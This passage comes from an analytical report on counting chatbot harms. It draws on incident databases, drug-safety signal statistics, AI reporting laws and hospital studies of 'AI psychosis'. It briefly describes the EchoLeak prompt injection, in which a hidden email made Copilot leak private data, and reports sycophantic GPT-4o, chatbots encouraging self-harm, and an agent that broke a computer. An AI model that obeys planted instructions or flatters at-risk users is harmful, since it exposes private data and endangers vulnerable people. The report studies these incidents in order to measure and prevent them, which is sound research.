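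The fourth row is plausible because OpenAI's scores come from conversations it called "challenging". If ordinary at-risk conversations are easier to handle, both totals are too high. The scores for 2024 are even less certain, because OpenAI published none for the models before GPT-4o, and the estimate uses GPT-4o's score for the whole year.

The fifth row concerns the at-risk share of 0.15%, which OpenAI published in October 2025 and the researchers applied to both years. People may have become more willing to confide in chatbots between those years. In a survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. If the at-risk share also doubled, total failures more than tripled.

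The researchers account for uncertainty by letting the true harm figures range from half to double their estimates, with a narrower range for the number of at-risk conversations. This gives a weight of 59% to "mitigating," 10% to "escalating" (more use and more harm per use) and 32% to no classification. But they draw errors in the two figures independently, even though they calculated one by multiplying the other by OpenAI's scores. An error in user numbers would therefore mostly cancel out of the failure rate. The main uncertainty is whether the scores apply to real conversations and to other companies' products, and the weights don't directly reflect this.

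Combining all products into one rate also hides how often chatbots fail the kinds of users involved in many of the best-known cases. Character.AI is popular with teenagers, but it had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, so the combined rate would barely change if its chatbots failed more often. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for character platforms.

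The databases mainly count deaths and injuries, while the usage estimate counts failed conversations, in which the chatbot replied badly. Most failed conversations presumably do not lead to an injury, so dividing the four cases by the millions of failed conversations would not give a reporting rate. Calculating one would require knowing how often a bad reply leads to an injury, and neither source contains that figure.

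The same method works better for self-driving cars. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million and 187 million miles in those years, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. The mileage is still an estimate, but the crash count does not depend on news coverage or on companies' scores for their own products.

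### Do tests miss the commonest harms to children?

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 reported incidents in which someone under 18 came to harm or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. For each incident, they recorded at most one harm to the child, at most one wider harm to society, and the failure most directly involved.

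| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share | Most frequent type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organization and oversight | 779 | 59% | Use that breaks the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behavior or technical failure | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

A third of the incidents involved sexualized images of children or child sexual exploitation, while the coders recorded self-harm as the main harm to the child in only 69. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking reflects what reaches the news, and they expect dependence on chatbots and gradual persuasion to be more common than the counts suggest.

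Two coders independently labeled a random sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement on Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance, was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures. By convention, firm conclusions require at least 0.80, so the researchers call their findings on failures provisional. The coders had the most trouble distinguishing breaches of contextual norms from breaches of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair shares a row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the counts for single types.

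Jiao and colleagues conclude that model testing alone cannot anticipate the most common routes to harm in their data. They write that a model "can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm." That is possible, but their data do not show it happening. The dataset records the date, failure, harms and a source for each incident, but not which tests the model underwent or how it scored. To test the claim directly, researchers would need to find the model version behind each incident and check whether existing tests covered the behavior that caused harm.

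The labels can't replace test results either, because a model test can catch some failures labeled as "deployment" failures. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a breach of contextual norms instead of a model defect, yet a tester could find the problem by telling the chatbot that the user is 13 and asking about those topics. Testers did this in 2023, according to an incident record that Allmendinger and colleagues reproduce, and My AI gave inappropriate advice in response to minors' messages.

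Some of the individual cases support a narrower version of the claim. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A test could measure how often the detector makes such mistakes, but it could not show that the school would let police respond before anyone had checked the image. In the case of Sewell Setzer, the teenager whose mother sued Character.AI, Jiao and colleagues argue that the harm could build up over months without any single reply breaking a rule. This is a good reason to distrust tests that score one reply at a time, but a weaker objection to model evaluations that run long conversations.

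In a separate study, Li and colleagues manually coded 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and it defines incidents more broadly. They too found that most incidents came from how people used the systems and that most harmed someone other than the user, so the pattern is unlikely to be a product of the OECD's software. But both studies draw on news reports, which often describe how someone used a system and rarely explain how the system's model works.

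### What an agent incident record should contain

Even an incident that passes all six filters usually enters a database without the evidence needed to explain it. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), entries generally lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. These gaps are especially serious for agents, because much of what an agent does happens between the user's request and the final answer. It may read web pages, run code and write a plan that the user never sees.

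One example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. Researchers showed that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability. Public accounts explain how the attack worked, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognized it as an outsider's instruction and complied anyway. The first problem might call for marking outside text more clearly, and the second for training the model to ignore commands in it.

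Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. System factors are design choices that stay the same across conversations, such as the training data and the developer's instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The researchers use this term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

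To tell these apart, they recommend that an incident report give the exact version of the model and system, settings such as the randomness of replies, the name and version of each tool, and a log of inputs and outputs with sensitive details removed. Developers should keep the complete logs for investigators, along with the model's written reasoning, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the incident.

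The history of changes would also matter for ordinary chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several training changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination. A user's transcript would show the flattery but not the changes behind it. A model's written reasoning also has to be read with caution, because the steps it writes down do not always match how it reached its answer.

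Logs may also disappear before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI stored nothing. If a company discovers after two months that an agent leaked its files, logs kept for the default 30 days will be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer when agents handle riskier work, such as financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

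Users can also publicize incidents themselves, without a reporter or a lawsuit. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris described in a public post how an agent with remote access to a computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. But such posts are as selective a sample as publicly shared chats, and a screenshot may leave out earlier instructions that would show whether the agent disobeyed its user or misunderstood an ambiguous request.

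Insurers could collect fuller records. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose a shared database that combines public reports with private data from policyholders. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They call for a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at the US standards agency NIST, modeled on NASA's system for aviation. Claims would add records of business losses that companies have good reason to keep out of the news, but someone harmed by a chatbot at home would seldom have a policy to claim on.

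## How drug safety turns case reports into warnings

When someone falls ill after taking a medicine, the patient, a relative or a doctor can report it to a national regulator. These spontaneous reports have many of the same faults as chatbot incident records: people choose whether to send them, often nobody has verified them, and they don't show how many people used the product in total. Drug safety specialists have still drawn useful warnings from them for six decades.

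### From thalidomide to 44 million reports

Companies sold thalidomide in more than 50 countries as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, suggested in a letter to *The Lancet* that the drug was causing birth defects. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that he had seen malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken it, compared with the usual 1.5%. A German doctor named Lenz raised the same suspicion at about the same time. Cases of phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs, had been appearing in Germany since at least 1959. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* gives an estimate of 12,000 affected infants, of whom 40% died.

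McBride needed only a few cases because phocomelia is so rare that even a small cluster stands out, and because he knew roughly how many malformations to expect among his patients. Chatbot cases have neither advantage, since suicide and psychosis also occur in many people who have never used a chatbot, and psychiatrists rarely know how many of their patients use one.

After thalidomide, governments set up permanent systems to collect such suspicions. The World Health Organization (WHO) started its drug monitoring program in 1968 with ten member countries (*WHODrug*). Its database, VigiBase, held 44 million reports by January 2026 (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 26.3 million reports in its own database, FAERS, at the end of 2025, and moved them to a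 new system, AEMS, in March 2026. The FDA cautions that it has not verified the reports and that they can't show how often a reaction occurs (Fierce Pharma, *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system*).

The databases differ in who reports to them. Consumers sent 53% of the FAERS reports that name a type of reporter, while physicians sent 71% of those in Japan's database, as Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) found in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*. Lawyers sent 2.5% of the FAERS reports. A database of chatbot harms would probably look more like FAERS, since users and relatives often know about the chats before any doctor does.

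### From a report to a decision

Drug safety specialists begin with a case definition, a written rule for which events count. For chatbots, a definition of "self-harm" would have to specify whether suicidal thoughts count or only acts, and how recently the person must have used the chatbot.

A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. Other details are often missing. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 60% of FAERS reports included the patient's age and 6% of VigiBase reports included the patient's weight. The requirements are deliberately minimal, because a regulator that insisted on complete medical records would learn about new dangers much later.

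The international guideline gives companies 15 calendar days to pass on the most urgent reports, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The guideline also separates spontaneous reports from solicited ones, which a company or researcher has asked for. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues gathered through a survey are closer to solicited reports, so they don't belong in a count of unprompted complaints.

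The next step is to remove duplicates. A doctor and a patient may report the same reaction, or a follow-up report may not be linked to the first. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed about 6 million of the 26.3 million FAERS reports as duplicates. Barrett and colleagues' software compares drugs, reactions, dates, age and sex. It gives more weight to rare matches, because two reports that name the same obscure drug are more likely to describe one patient than two that name paracetamol. But only 54% of the pairs of drug reports it flagged were real duplicates, and it found 40% to 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set.

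Analysts then screen the remaining reports for signals, which are suspected links between a product and a harm that are strong enough to investigate. Clinicians read the reports behind each signal, often using the Naranjo or WHO-UMC criteria to judge causation. If they still suspect a link, researchers try to confirm it in data that include people who were not harmed, such as insurance claims. Regulators can then add a warning, restrict use or withdraw the product. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) divides this process into six steps, from signal detection to a recommendation for action. Three of them (validation, confirmation and prioritization) come between detection and full assessment.

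### How analysts screen the reports

Since the reports have no denominator, analysts compare them with one another. They look for disproportionality, meaning that a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products'. The table gives an invented example for chatbot A.

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other products | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |

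The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (12 / 400) / (30 / 6,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (12 / 388) / (30 / 5,970) = 6.2

The PRR and ROR are close, as is usual when a harm is rare. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the PRR the other way round, dividing A's share of the self-harm reports by its share of all other reports. For the same table, this gives a PRR of 4.7, while the ROR is still 6.2.

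Panajotovikj and Mestres count a pair as a signal if it has at least five reports and the lower end of the PRR's 95% interval is above 1. Product A meets both criteria, with 12 reports and an interval from 3.1 to 11.6. But the PRR compares shares of reports rather than risks. If A's users also sent in 1,200 complaints about wrong answers, its PRR would fall to 1.5, even though the number of self-harm reports had not changed.

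Other measures start from an expected count, the number of self-harm reports A would have if self-harm made up the same share of its reports as of all reports together:

expected = 42 × 400 / 6,400 = 2.6

The observed count is 12, so the ratio of observed to expected is 4.6. Such ratios are unstable when counts are small. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a drug has one report of a reaction and an expected count of 0.01, so the ratio is 100.

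Bayesian measures deal with this by starting from the assumption that most products have no special link with most harms. This adjustment, called shrinkage, pulls ratios based on small counts toward 1 and has much less effect on those based on large counts. In the simplest version, analysts add 0.5 to both counts. The ratio of 100 becomes 1.5 / 0.51, or 2.9, while A's ratio of 4.6 only falls to 12.5 / 3.1, or 4.0.

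The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of a shrunken ratio like this one. For product A, it is log₂(4.0) = 2.0. An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, and each additional point means a doubling of the ratio. An older formula that Tan and colleagues describe gives 1.8 here.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) takes its starting assumption from the database. A program called the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker uses all the product-harm pairs to estimate how many have ratios near 1 and how many have higher ones. It combines this estimate with the count for one pair to get a range of plausible ratios, and the EBGM is their geometric mean. We can't calculate it from the table above because it depends on the rest of the database. With the simple assumption from the previous paragraphs, the geometric mean for A would be about 3.8.

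Shrinkage matters most in large databases. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 8,485 drugs and 24,537 reaction terms, which makes more than 200 million possible pairs. Many would look alarming by chance if analysts judged each separately. A chatbot database would have far fewer products and probably fewer kinds of harm, so chance would be a smaller problem than bias.

### What publicity does to the numbers

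Suppose a newspaper now runs a story about a death linked to product A. The product doesn't change, but relatives who had never thought of reporting now do, and A's self-harm reports triple from 12 to 36, raising its total reports to 424.

| | Before the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| A's self-harm reports | 12 of 400 | 36 of 424 |
| PRR (95% interval) | 6.0 (3.1 to 11.6) | 17.0 (10.6 to 27.3) |
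| ROR | 6.2 | 18.5 |
| Expected count | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Information component | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Every measure rises, and the interval no longer includes the original PRR. Shrinkage doesn't help, because it guards against small counts, and the count has risen from 12 to 36. If the story had tripled every kind of report about A, the PRR would have stayed at 6.0. The PRR rose because the story encouraged reports of one harm from one product's users, as coverage of chatbot deaths has tended to do.

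Real surges are harder to interpret because use and attention often rise together. Reports about COVID-19 vaccines make up 57.8% of VAERS, the US vaccine database, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. Huge numbers of people received the vaccines within a short time, and the news constantly covered possible side effects. We can't tell from the share alone how much each contributed. Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded these reports when they looked for signals so that the surge wouldn't distort the results for other products.

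Analysts can check whether publicity inflated a signal by sorting reports by the date they were filed. If the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) was already 6.0 before a news story appeared, the story can't have caused that part of the signal. Analysts can also sort reports by when the harm happened, because a sudden run of reports about events from previous years points to publicity more than to a new danger. Timestamped transcripts would make this check easier for AI harms than it usually is for drugs.

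### How many harms go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98% unreported, which means that between 2% and 18% of reactions were reported. Two drugs with equal numbers of reports could therefore differ ninefold in the number of people harmed.

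Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but not reliably. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. In Canada, doctors and others reported only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction and found that under-reporting seemed less severe for fatal cases. For some reactions they found more reports than hospital episodes, so the two sources can't have been counting the same events in the same way.

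Under-reporting distorts the PRR mainly when A's users report a larger or smaller share of self-harm episodes than other products' users do. Otherwise, as in a case-control study, the missing reports largely cancel out. Someone who has formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot may be less willing to report a self-harm episode than someone who uses a search assistant, which would make the companion product look safer than it is.

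### When case reports were enough, and when they misled

Regulators and companies have sometimes acted on case reports without waiting for a confirming study. Abbott withdrew the antibiotic temafloxacin in June 1992, months after its US launch, because doctors had reported dozens of serious reactions, including deaths. Some patients' red blood cells had broken down soon after they took the drug. The reaction was unusual and quick, and doctors had other antibiotics to prescribe, so waiting for a trial would have put patients at risk for little benefit.

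Case reports about mental health have proved less reliable. Smokers who took varenicline to help them quit reported depression and suicidal behavior, and in 2009 the FDA required its strongest warning. EAGLES, a later randomized trial of about 8,000 smokers, compared varenicline with other treatments and a placebo and found no significant increase in serious psychiatric events. The FDA removed the warning in 2016. Giving up nicotine can itself disturb mood, and smokers already have a higher suicide rate than non-smokers, so many of the reported events would presumably have happened without the drug.

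The same problem could easily arise with chatbots, because lonely or depressed people may turn to them more. But varenicline shows only that such a signal can be false. The case reports on the drug had nothing like the messages in which ChatGPT encouraged Zane Shamblin, and such a transcript is direct evidence of what the product did.

Lawsuits can also prolong a false safety signal. The makers of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it in 1983 while facing many lawsuits over birth defects. Large studies found no increase in birth defects, but American women had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again. A warning on a chatbot could do similar harm if it drove away people the chatbot was helping, so regulators also need some estimate of the chatbot's benefits.

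### Testing while reports are still arriving

Regulators want to act early, but they can't rerun an ordinary test after each new report. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, running the test often enough will eventually raise an alarm about a safe product. Dai and colleagues solve this problem for tests of whether one group of users is over-represented among the reports.

Their best-performing method works like a series of bets. Each group starts with a score of 1, and after every report the method multiplies the score by

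1 + λ × (x − βμ)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and μ is the group's share of all users. β is the degree of over-representation the test is designed to detect, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The method adjusts λ based on earlier reports.

In an invented example, teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users, and we want to know whether they send more than twice that share of harm reports. Then βμ is 0.2. With λ at 1, a report from a teenager multiplies the score by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If teenagers send 20% of reports or fewer, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. If we test ten groups this way, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often analysts check the scores.

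If teenagers actually send half of the reports, their score will typically reach 200 after about 29 reports. The test is much slower when the difference is smaller, so if they send 30%, it will take about 190 reports, even with the best choice of λ.

Dai and colleagues tried this on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Set to detect twofold over-representation among 29 groups, the betting method would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In a second test, with simulated complaints about mortgage refusals and 115 groups, the method needed an average of 638 reports to detect over-representation by a factor of 1.2. That figure assumed that people with the strongest complaints were the most likely to report. Raising the factor to 1.8 increased the average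 to more than 16,000.

A regulator could run this test on chatbot reports, but would need to know what share of users are teenagers, which the company is best placed to estimate. News coverage could also violate the basic test's assumption that reports are independent draws from an unchanging mix. For example, a widely read story about a teenager's death could prompt many parents to file reports at once. The test would correctly find that teenagers were over-represented among the reports, but this would no longer be good evidence that they were at greater risk.

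### What changes when the product is a chatbot

A drug's active ingredient stays the same from month to month, but a company can change a chatbot within a week and keep its name, so grouping reports by product name can hide a dangerous version. Suppose product A's 400 reports are split evenly among four versions, and one version accounts for nine of the 12 self-harm reports. That version's PRR would be 18, while the other three together would have a PRR of 2. Analysts who knew only the product name would calculate a PRR of 6.0 for A, and might keep investigating after the company had retired the version responsible. But splitting reports by version leaves fewer in each group, and if versions lasted only a week, few would reach the minimum of five reports.

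Researchers studying chatbots also lack anything like prescription records. When reports suggest that a drug may be causing harm, researchers can often count how many people filled a prescription for it and compare their health with that of similar patients. Chatbot use is harder to track because many people use several chatbots, sometimes without an account. Only the companies have comparable records, and those seldom cover users' later health.

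Having few products to compare is a less obvious problem. The expected count for a product includes the product's own reports, which hardly matters when it is one drug among thousands. But if one chatbot accounted for 80% of all reports, its observed count for self-harm would be at most 1.25 times the expected count, even if every self-harm report concerned that chatbot. The information component could not exceed about 0.3. The PRR has no such ceiling, but it would depend on the few reports about other products. Disproportionality can show whether one product is worse than its rivals, so it can't reveal a fault they share. If all chatbots encouraged self-harm equally often, every ratio would be near 1.

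Analysts could add other consumer products to the comparison, such as social networks and video games. The PRR would then depend heavily on which products they chose, since users complain about different things for each. Publishing several comparisons would be better than picking one.

Chatbot cases have a large advantage over drug cases because the transcript is a nearly complete record of the exposure. A drug report may name a pill but not show whether the patient took it on the day in question. A transcript contains each message, often with its time, and a company could add the model version that produced each reply. Reviewers can check whether the suspected behavior occurred and whether it came before or after the first sign of illness. They can also recognize duplicate reports by the wording of the transcripts, even when a newspaper and a lawsuit describe the person differently.

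This also allows analysts to screen reports by the chatbot's behavior instead of its brand. They could check whether hospital stays were more common in reports where the chatbot claimed to be sentient than in reports where it did not. This would work even with only one product on the market, and reports from before and after a new version could be counted together. Selection bias would remain, since someone still has to decide to send the report, but no drug regulator has such detailed information about exposure.

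### What AI companies must report by law

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a government reporting system for AI that borrows from drug, vaccine and aviation safety. Developers would have to report, and users could report voluntarily. They advise starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because systems with broad criteria have sometimes collected more reports than anyone could use. They also expect the system to catch harms that nobody anticipated. These two aims conflict if the definition lists the ways harm can occur, since few people drafting such a list in 2024 would have included delusions about mathematics. A definition based on outcomes, such as death or a hospital stay, would be narrow but would still have covered them.

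The laws passed so far mostly take a different approach, as the table shows.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Would one user's suicide or psychosis count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death | Possibly, but an ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with "systemic risk") | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code says 10 days for a death | Yes, if the model probably led to a death or serious harm to health |
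| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | State of New York | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services | State suicide prevention office | Once a year, from July 2027 | Not as a case; a referral would add one to the total |

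The EU's definition of a serious incident covers a single death or serious harm to one person's health. A psychotic episode that put someone in hospital would plausibly qualify, and the voluntary code mentions mental health. But the incident has to result from the AI "directly or indirectly," and the company is the first to judge whether it did. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different bodies, and that nobody is required to combine or publish them. Without access to the reports, outside researchers could not calculate a PRR.

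SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. One suicide falls far below that threshold. A single death can count if a developer has lost control of a model, but a chatbot that flatters a suicidal user is not out of control in the law's sense. Sixty separate user deaths over a year would not count as one incident either, although 60 deaths from a drug would each be reportable. Illinois has passed a similar law for large developers, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027 and later requires annual independent audits.

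SB 243 comes closest to covering the harms in most incident transcripts, but the count of crisis referrals it requires is hard to interpret. If a chatbot's referrals double in a year, more users may be in danger, or the chatbot may have become better at recognizing those who are. The count also omits people who expressed suicidal thoughts but got no referral, whom a safety investigator would most want to find. New York's companion chatbot law requires a protocol for responding to suicidal users but does not require reports of individual harms.

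Drug companies work under a stricter rule that makes them report a serious, unexpected reaction in even one patient within 15 days if somebody suspects the drug, before anyone has shown that the drug caused it. A similar rule for chatbots would bring in many false alarms, as the varenicline reports did, but analysts need reports before they can screen them for signals.

Even that rule would work only if the company learned what had happened. In drug safety, the deadline starts when the company receives the report, but a chatbot company usually sees only that an account is no longer being used. Shamblin's parents did not know for two months that his logs existed. A public form that let relatives report a death and consent to the release of the transcript would help, and it could be set up without waiting for a law.

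## Hospital records and company-wide chat logs

Hospitals can count their patients and AI companies can count their users, so both can supply the denominator that lawsuits, donated logs and incident databases lack. But hospitals seldom see what a chatbot wrote, and companies seldom learn what happened to a user afterwards.

### A search of Danish psychiatric notes

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched about 10.7 million notes that staff had written on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each suggested by ChatGPT, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP."

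Only 181 notes, from 126 patients, contained any of the terms. Two researchers independently read every note and judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, then settled disagreements by discussion. They concluded that it might have for 38 patients, or 0.07% of the total. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems. Eleven patients had delusions, six were suicidal or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder.

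The criteria were broad enough to count a patient because a chatbot was the subject of a delusion, or because the patient had asked one about suicide methods. A patient who asked that may already have been suicidal, so the 38 are cases of possible harm. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as for company or as a kind of talk therapy. The two numbers don't measure the balance of harm and benefit, because clinicians have more reason to write about a chatbot that features in a delusion than about one used for company.

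### The Vanderbilt study

The 0.013% figure for "AI psychosis" comes from Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they identified 28 cases among 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The denominator includes patients who never had psychosis and patients who never used a chatbot, so the risk among patients with psychosis who use chatbots must be higher, but the study can't show how much higher.

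*'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in which researchers searched 578,058 records for words related to AI, kept patients with a psychosis diagnosis and read their notes. This left 73 people. The researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, and 17 used chatbots in ordinary ways.

Seventeen of the 28 people with "AI psychosis" (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports this as a sign that such patients may be especially vulnerable. The 61% can't show this without a comparison group. Three of the 17 ordinary users were in a first episode, which gives an odds ratio of about 7 (approximate 95% interval 1.7 to 31).

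That supports Dolan's reading, but some of the difference could come from how clinicians take histories. They probably take a fuller history when someone first becomes psychotic than when a patient of ten years relapses, so they may find harmful chatbot use more often in first episodes.

The researchers also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new ones in only three. So for at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients, they did not conclude that the chatbot had started the illness. Their rating system has not been clinically validated, and a note written weeks into an illness is poor evidence of what came first.

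Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers point to that model's known sycophancy. But chatbot use was also growing fast, so most cases would probably have come after the release even if the risk per user had stayed the same.

The Danish and American results are fairly close. The 11 Danish patients with delusions make up 0.02% of the patients in that study, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt. Both figures could still be far too low, because they depend on what clinicians wrote down.

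### Why clinical notes undercount

Chatbot use appears in a medical record only if the patient or a relative mentions it, usually because someone asked, and a clinician writes it down. A researcher can find the note only if it contains one of the search terms. The Danish search would have missed a note saying that a patient "talks to an AI all night" or one naming another company's chatbot.

Danish hospital staff seem to have rarely recorded patients' chatbot use. Only 0.23% of patients had a note that mentioned it, although half were 27 or younger. If one patient in ten had used a chatbot, the notes would have mentioned fewer than one in 40 of those users. Østergaard told NR Times that the study had found "the tip of the iceberg" (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*).

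*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with insomnia, confusion, a mild fever and delusions of grandeur. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. If her parents had not looked at the phone, her doctors might have recorded the delusions without mentioning the chatbot.

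*The Parallel Consultation* points out that even a patient who admits to using a chatbot may not reveal what they told it. A clinician who writes "uses ChatGPT" has recorded the exposure but not the chatbot's replies.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends asking patients which models they use, how often and for what, and how this use affects their work and relationships. If hospitals start asking these questions, they will record more cases even if harm does not increase. This may already be happening in Denmark, where notes mentioning chatbots became more common over the study period. Østergaard attributes part of that increase to greater awareness among staff. But if clinicians asked every patient, they could also count how many use chatbots and stay well, a number neither study could estimate.

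### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI can examine conversations without waiting for anyone to report them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
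| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. Some people appear in more than one row. The share of users affected at some point in a year would be higher than the weekly share, but how much higher depends on whether the same people show these signs every week.

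OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation, having clinicians review its definitions, and measuring how often such conversations occurred. It calls the results initial and warns that they "may change materially" as its methods and users change. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports a higher number of weekly users, more than 900 million, but gives no new estimate of how many are in distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports better replies on internal tests but also gives no new estimate.

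### How false positives swamp a rare condition

OpenAI also acknowledges a problem familiar from medical screening. When a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose 0.1% of a million users, or 1,000 people, are in crisis. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 90% of them, or 900 people. If it has 99% specificity, it correctly passes over 99% of the other 999,000 users but flags the remaining 1%, or 9,990 people. Only about 8% of the 10,890 people flagged are in crisis. Using the flagged share as the prevalence would give 1.1%, eleven times the true figure.

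| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 1.09% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 0.19% |
| 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0.10% |

Researchers who know a classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A small change in the rate of false flags could greatly change an estimate like OpenAI's 0.07%. Suppose that figure was the raw share of users flagged by a classifier that catches 90% of affected users. If the classifier also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unaffected users, the true share would be about 0.067%. If it wrongly flagged five in 10,000, the true share would be about 0.022%, a third as large. Missed cases make the raw share too low. If the classifier made no false flags but caught only half of the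 affected users, the true share would be 0.14%. In its post, OpenAI gives neither error rate and doesn't explain whether it corrected for them.

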